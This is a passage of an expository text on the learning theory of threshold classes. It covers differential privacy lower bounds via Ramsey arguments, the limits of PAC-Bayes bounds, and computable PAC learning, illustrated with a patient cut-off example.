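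Thresholds are the only obstacle to online learning. *Private PAC learning implies finite Littlestone dimension* (Alon, Livni and colleagues, 2018) restates a theorem that Saharon Shelah proved in model theory. A class H contains N thresholds if there are instances x_1, …, x_N and hypotheses h_1, …, h_N in H such that h_i labels x_j as 1 exactly when j ≤ i. A class that contains N thresholds has Littlestone dimension at least ⌊log₂ N⌋, and a class of Littlestone dimension λ contains at least ⌊log₂ λ⌋ thresholds. So a class has infinite Littlestone dimension exactly when it contains arbitrarily long finite sequences of thresholds.

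### Private learning of finite classes

The learner that returns the largest positive level publishes one patient's exact protein level. Differential privacy is a condition that excludes such disclosures. A randomized learner A is (ρ, τ)-differentially private if, for any two samples S and S′ that differ in one example and any set E of possible outputs,

Pr(A(S) is in E) ≤ e^ρ Pr(A(S′) is in E) + τ.

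The literature writes ε and δ for ρ and τ, but here those letters already stand for the error and the failure probability. Privacy is pure if τ = 0 and approximate if τ is positive but tiny. With ρ = 0.1 and pure privacy, changing one patient's data changes the probability of any outcome by at most about 11 percent.

*What Can We Learn Privately?* (Kasiviswanathan, Lee and colleagues, 2008) introduced private PAC learning and showed that on the order of log |H| examples suffice for finite classes, even under pure privacy. The exponential mechanism gives a short proof in the realizable case. It returns h with probability proportional to the weight e^(−ρM/2), where M is the number of mistakes h makes on the sample. Changing one example changes each M by at most 1, so each weight and the sum of all weights change by a factor of at most e^(ρ/2). Each probability therefore changes by a factor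 of at most e^ρ.

The target makes no mistakes and has weight 1, so the probability of a bad output is at most the total weight of the bad hypotheses. On average over samples, a hypothesis with true error above ε has weight at most e^(−εm(1 − e^(−ρ/2))). Adding up over the class shows that

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (ε(1 − e^(−ρ/2)))

examples are enough. This is the finite-class theorem with one extra factor in the denominator. At ε = δ = 0.05 and ρ = 1, the scientist needs 387 patients for her 101 cut-offs instead of 153, and 2,408 for cut-offs in 64 bits instead of 948.

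In ordinary PAC learning, the dependence on |H| came from a wasteful proof, but under pure privacy it is real. Suppose there are N whole-number cut-offs. For each target t, let half of all patients have level t and the other half t + 1. Only h_t has an error below 1/2, so there is some sample S_t on which a successful learner returns h_t with probability at least 1 − δ. We can turn S_t into any other fixed sample by changing at most m patients, and each change divides this probability by at most e^ρ. On that one fixed sample, the learner therefore returns each of the N thresholds with probability at least (1 − δ)e^(−ρm). These probabilities add up to at most 1, so

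m ≥ (ln N + ln(1 − δ)) / ρ.

The right-hand side grows without bound as N increases. This argument covers only learners that return thresholds, because a function that is not a threshold can be accurate for many targets at once. *Õptimal Differentially Private Learning of Thresholds and Quasi-Concave Optimization* (Cohen, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) reports that Feldman and Xiao later proved a lower bound of the same order for all purely private learners.

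### Approximate privacy and the iterated logarithm

With approximate privacy, each changed patient can also subtract τ from the probability. Once e^(−ρm) is smaller than τ, the argument above no longer works, and learners can do much better. The number of examples they need depends on the iterated logarithm log* N, which is the number of times one must take the base-2 logarithm, starting from N, to reach 1 or less. For N = 65,536 the successive values are 16, 4, 2 and 1, so log* N = 4. It is 5 for both 2^64 and 2^65,536, a number with 19,729 digits.

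The first learner of this kind, by Beimel and colleagues in 2013, needed on the order of 8^(log* N) examples, up to lower-order factors. For 64-bit levels that is 32,768, compared with log₂ N = 64 for pure privacy, so ignoring constants, the learner improved on pure privacy only for much larger N. Later learners reduced the order to 2^(log* N) and then to (log* N)^1.5. Cohen and colleagues reduced it to log* N, again up to lower-order factors.

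These later learners solve a simpler task, the interior point problem, which is to return any value between the smallest and largest of a set of levels. If the set consists of the n highest ill levels and the n lowest healthy levels in the sample, any cut-off in that range mislabels at most n sampled patients. Without privacy the problem is trivial, since any of the given levels is a solution.

The algorithm that Cohen and colleagues analyse works in rounds, each of which removes a slice of the data and uses only that slice. Although each patient is used in at most one round, removing the lowest patient shifts the boundaries of all later slices, so every round can change. Cohen and colleagues add random noise to the size of each slice, so that the boundaries with and without that patient soon match again. They prove that the privacy parameter ρ then doesn't deteriorate with the number of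 rounds, which removes the extra factor of √(log* N).

### Why no private learner handles all thresholds

The remaining dependence on N is unavoidable. Alon and colleagues proved that every approximately private learner for thresholds on N levels needs at least on the order of log* N examples, even if it can return functions that are not thresholds.

A learner might treat levels arbitrarily, for example by handling even and odd numbers differently. The first part of the proof uses Ramsey's theorem to find a large subset of levels on which only the order matters. The theorem guarantees regular patterns in any sufficiently large structure. If the sample comes from this subset and half of its labels equal 1, the probability that the learner labels a new level x as 1 depends, up to a small error, only on how many sampled levels are at most x.

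The second part changes a single patient's level. An accurate learner assigns label 1 to low levels with probability at least 2/3 and to high levels with probability at most 1/3. Between the low and high levels, this probability can change only at the m sampled levels, so at one of them it drops by at least an amount of order 1/m. If we move the level of the patient at that drop within the gap between the neighbouring sampled levels, the drop moves with it. Someone who saw on the order of m² log m independent outputs for the same sample could find the drop by binary search and so discover the patient's level.

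Privacy limits how well this can work, because the r outputs together are (rρ, rτ)-private with respect to that patient. The counting argument from pure privacy, with r in place of m, shows that the patient can have at most about e^(rρ) possible levels, so the size of the regular subset is at most exponential in roughly m². But Ramsey's theorem guarantees a regular subset whose size is roughly the logarithm of N taken m times. These bounds contradict each other if N is large enough compared with m, so m must grow at least in proportion to log* N.

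No sample size is enough for private learning of thresholds on an infinite set of levels. This holds for the real line and for the whole numbers, where the class of thresholds is countable. It also holds for decision stumps, because they include thresholds. Rounding the data therefore has a benefit here that it did not have in PAC learning. Private learning becomes possible if the laboratory stores both levels and cut-offs in 64 bits.

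The proof needs τ to be at most of order 1/(m² log m), because the r outputs multiply τ by r. *New Lower Bounds for Private PAC Learning* (Dharangutte and Sanyal, 2026) proves the same lower bound while requiring only that τ be below a constant divided by m. It also shows that the numbers of samples needed for private learning add up when a class contains several independent threshold problems. For boxes in n dimensions whose sides take N possible values, the earlier lower bound was of order n + log* N. The new one is n log* N, which matches the best known learner up to logarithmic factors. For half-spaces in n dimensions, the paper gives the same lower bound, but the best upper bound it cites is of order n^2.5 log* N.

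Later work by Alon and others established that a class is learnable with approximate privacy exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite, which is also the condition for online learnability. The number of examples a private learner needs is much less clear. For VC dimension d and Littlestone dimension λ, the best general lower bound is of order d + log* λ, and the best upper bound, by Moran and Yan, is of order λ log λ. Dharangutte and Sanyal construct pairs of classes with the same d and λ in which one class needs on the order of d log*(λ/d) examples and the other d + log* λ, up to logarithmic factors. Therefore d and λ alone do not determine the sample size, even up to such factors.

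### PAC-Bayes: a divergence in place of the count

The Occam bound gave each hypothesis its own weight, and it failed for real-valued thresholds because most of them have weight 0. PAC-Bayes bounds seem to solve this problem by letting the learner return a probability distribution Q over hypotheses, called a posterior, from which it draws a fresh hypothesis for each prediction. Let P be a distribution over hypotheses, called the prior, that does not depend on the sample. With probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior Q satisfies

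L_D(Q) ≤ L_S(Q) + C √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(√m/δ)) / m),

where C is a constant and L_D(Q) and L_S(Q) are the average true and sample errors of hypotheses drawn from Q. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(Q/P) under Q. If Q puts all its probability on one hypothesis h, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)), as in the Occam bound, and if P is also uniform on a finite class, it is ln|H|.

A distribution concentrated on a single real cut-off has infinite divergence from a continuous prior, but one spread uniformly over an interval of cut-offs can have finite divergence. In the earlier example of five patients, every cut-off from 4.0 up to 5.2 fits. If the prior P is uniform between 0 and 10 and Q is uniform on that interval, the divergence is ln(10/1.2), or about 2.1. With 1,000 patients and evenly spread levels, the interval is about 0.02 wide and the divergence is about 6.2, so the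 bound is useful. The lecture notes *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) present PAC-Bayes as Occam's razor extended to uncountable sets of rules.

For other distributions it is not, and Livni and Moran (2020), in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework*, proved that no choice of learner or prior can fix this. For every learner, every sample size m and every number B, there is a realizable distribution on which, with probability at least 1/16, either KL(Q‖P) exceeds B or the true error exceeds 1/4. This holds for any prior, even one that depends on the distribution. By the interval proof, 19 patients are enough for any consistent learner to have error at most 1/4 with probability 0.99. For such a learner, the divergence must exceed B with probability above 0.05 on that distribution, so the PAC-Bayes bound cannot certify what the interval proof guarantees.

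The learner that returns the largest positive level is the simplest example of the difficulty. Suppose the sample has m patients, each equally likely to have any level from 1 to N, and the true cut-off is N/2. The learner returns any given positive level with probability at most m/N. A prior can give probability 1/K or more to at most K cut-offs, so taking K = N/(2m) shows that the divergence is above ln(N/(2m)) about half of the time. This bound is about 15.8 for 72 patients and a billion levels, and it grows without limit as N does.

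A learner can avoid this by choosing a cut-off uniformly at random between the highest ill and the lowest healthy level in the sample. However, the divergence again grows with N if the levels are 10, 100, 1,000, and so on up to 10^N. At least 90 percent of the range between the two sampled levels then lies between the lowest healthy level and the next level down, so the random cut-off nearly always has the same effect as one just below the lowest healthy level. Choosing uniformly on a logarithmic scale fixes this case but fails for levels that grow faster still.

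No single distribution is hard for every learner, because a learner that knew the distribution could choose from a fixed ε-cover, such as the 20 quantile cut-offs from the discretization argument. A uniform prior on those cut-offs gives a divergence of at most ln 20. Livni and Moran therefore build a separate distribution for each learner. They use a Ramsey argument like the one in the privacy proof to find a large set R of levels on which only the order matters, then spread the patients evenly over R. Their proof is more involved than the privacy proof because PAC-Bayes bounds only have to hold for typical samples, while privacy has to hold for all samples.

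As before, the posterior has a drop of order 1/m at some sampled level, and the drop moves with that patient. On the order of m² draws from Q, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to find it. The prior cannot move with the patient, so for most positions the same search on draws from P would succeed with probability only about 1/|R|, again up to factors that depend on m. Two distributions that differ this clearly after m² draws must have a divergence of at least order ln|R|/m² per draw. For fixed m, choosing a larger R makes this lower bound arbitrarily large. Useful PAC-Bayes bounds for thresholds on N levels therefore require at least on the order of log* N examples.

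Reviewers objected that this version of the PAC-Bayes bound is far from the tightest. According to the NeurIPS meta-review of *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (2020), Livni and Moran replied that a sharper bound by Seeger can fail too. This is plausible, because Seeger's bound also contains the divergence that their theorem shows can be arbitrarily large.

One way around this limitation is to change what the prior may depend on. *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information* (2021) restates the limitation and proves bounds that cover VC classes. As in symmetrization, we draw 2m examples in pairs and toss a coin to choose the training example from each pair. Conditional mutual information measures how much the learner's output reveals about the coin tosses to someone who already knows all 2m examples. The learner that returns the largest positive level must return one of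 the 2m levels or 0, so its output reveals at most ln(2m + 1) nats about the tosses. For 72 patients, this bound is about 5 nats under any distribution.

### Learners that are computer programs

The halving algorithm, ERM and the well-ordered learners of the previous section were defined as functions, with no requirement that a program could compute them. In 2020 Agarwal and colleagues began to study computable PAC learning, in which the learner must be a program that reads the sample and outputs another program, the classifier. The instances are whole numbers or anything whole numbers can encode, so measurability is not a problem. There is no limit on running time.

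Finite classes of computable functions keep their guarantee when the learner must be a program, because it can run every hypothesis on the sample, count the mistakes and return the best one. For an infinite class whose hypotheses can be listed by a program, the learner can search the list until a hypothesis fits the sample. If the labels are realizable, this search always ends, and with finite VC dimension the output meets the PAC guarantee. With noisy labels, the learner may never be able to rule out a better hypothesis later on the list. For thresholds it can stop after finding all m + 1 labellings of m distinct levels, but in general it has no such known set of labellings to check against.

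Sterkenburg (2022), in *On characterizations of learnability with computable learners*, proved that this obstacle can be fatal. In the class Agarwal and colleagues had proposed, the instances are programs, numbered 0, 1, 2, …, and there is one hypothesis for each number of steps s:

h_s(x) = 1 if program x halts within s steps when its input is x, and 0 otherwise.

The functions h_s are thresholds on the halting time of x, so the VC dimension is 1. A program can compute each h_s and list them all, so the class is computably learnable in the realizable setting. But no program can compute the halting times, because that would solve the halting problem. Sterkenburg showed that no computable learner works in the agnostic setting, even if it may return functions outside the class.

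The proof assumes a learner that needs m examples. By the coin-tossing argument, any 2m distinct instances have a labelling on which this learner does badly, and a program B can find one by trying them all. Since the learner succeeds on every labelling that the class produces, the class cannot produce the one B finds. A standard theorem of computability lets us write 2m different programs that each have access to the numbers of the whole group. Each program runs B on these numbers and halts exactly when B labels it 1. For large enough s, h_s therefore produces exactly the labelling B found, which is a contradiction. The argument does not apply to a learner for the realizable setting, because such a learner may run forever on a sample that no hypothesis fits, and then B would never finish.

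For ordinary thresholds, it is easy to name an impossible labelling, since no threshold labels a as 0 and b as 1 when the levels satisfy a < b. *Find a witness or shatter* (Delle Rose et al., 2023) uses this idea to define the effective VC dimension as the smallest n for which a program can take any n + 1 distinct instances and output a labelling that no hypothesis produces. The paper proves that a class is computably learnable in the agnostic setting exactly when this number is finite. *On the Computability of Multiclass PAC Learning* (Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner, 2025) extends this characterization to problems with any finite number of labels.

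A class's effective VC dimension is never smaller than its VC dimension. Kattermann and Krapp (2026), in *Recursively Enumerably Representable Classes and Computable Versions of the Fundamental Theorem*, showed that no other general relation holds between the two. For any d ≥ 1 and any larger value, including infinity, they construct a class with VC dimension d and that larger value as its effective VC dimension. A program can list all members of the class, and each member labels only finitely many instances 1.

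Their paper also explains why this seldom matters in practice. If a program can carry out ERM on every sample, the two dimensions are equal, because the program can find an impossible labelling of d + 1 instances by running ERM on all 2^(d+1) labellings and picking one for which mistakes remain. A program can do this for thresholds on rational levels, so their effective dimension is 1 and the usual sample sizes apply. Akbari and Harrison-Trainer, in *Computable learning of natural hypothesis classes* (2024), argue that the known counterexamples are unnatural because they rely on lists of programs. They prove that, under mild assumptions such as that a program can list the class, every PAC learnable class that is natural in a precise sense is computably learnable.

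A computably learnable class need not itself be listable. Kattermann and Krapp show that, if the learner must return members of the class and its sample size must be computable, learnability depends on having a suitable listable subclass. This subclass must be learnable in the same sense and produce exactly the same labellings of finite samples. For thresholds on rational levels, the rational cut-offs serve this purpose, much as they did for measurability. The full class with all real cut-offs is uncountable and contains functions that no program computes, yet a program can learn it. It therefore seems to answer a question that their 2025 preprint lists as open, whether a computably learnable class can contain uncomputable hypotheses.

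For listable classes of any VC dimension, they prove a weaker guarantee, in which the sample size may depend on the hypothesis the learner is compared with. The learner scores each hypothesis by its number of mistakes plus a penalty that grows with its place on the list, and picks the lowest score. The penalty resembles the unequal weights of the Occam bound, but here it also lets the program stop searching. Once the penalty exceeds the largest possible score of the first hypothesis, no later hypothesis can score lower.

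### Programs that read real numbers

A program cannot read a real number in full, only better and better approximations to it. If a patient's level is exactly t, every approximation is also compatible with a level slightly above t, so the program can never determine whether x ≤ t. Therefore, no threshold strictly inside the range of levels is computable on all real levels. *On computable learning of continuous features* (Ackerman, Asilis and colleagues, 2021) avoids the problem by allowing only cut-offs whose digits a program can generate and only levels whose digits no program can generate. A level then never equals a cut-off, so a program can always determine which is larger. The restriction excludes only countably many levels, so it makes no difference for distributions without atoms.

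Even so, the learner that returns the largest positive level in the sample as its cut-off fails, because a new patient might have exactly that level. Ackerman and colleagues' learner instead searches a list of the rational numbers for the first one that separates the ill from the healthy patients in the sample. The search always ends if the labels are realizable. The learner is consistent, so 72 patients are enough here too.

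Ackerman and colleagues also construct a computable learner for thresholds, but no program can calculate how large a sample it needs. The learner finds a rational cut-off as before and then rounds it down. To set the precision with m patients, it runs all numbered programs in parallel until m of them have halted, and keeps as many binary digits after the point as the number of the last one to halt. Each number appears only once, so the precision eventually exceeds any limit, and the learner succeeds for all distributions whose density stays below a fixed bound. But a program that calculated a sufficient sample size for every ε could be used to tell when all the low-numbered programs that ever halt had done so, which would solve the halting problem.
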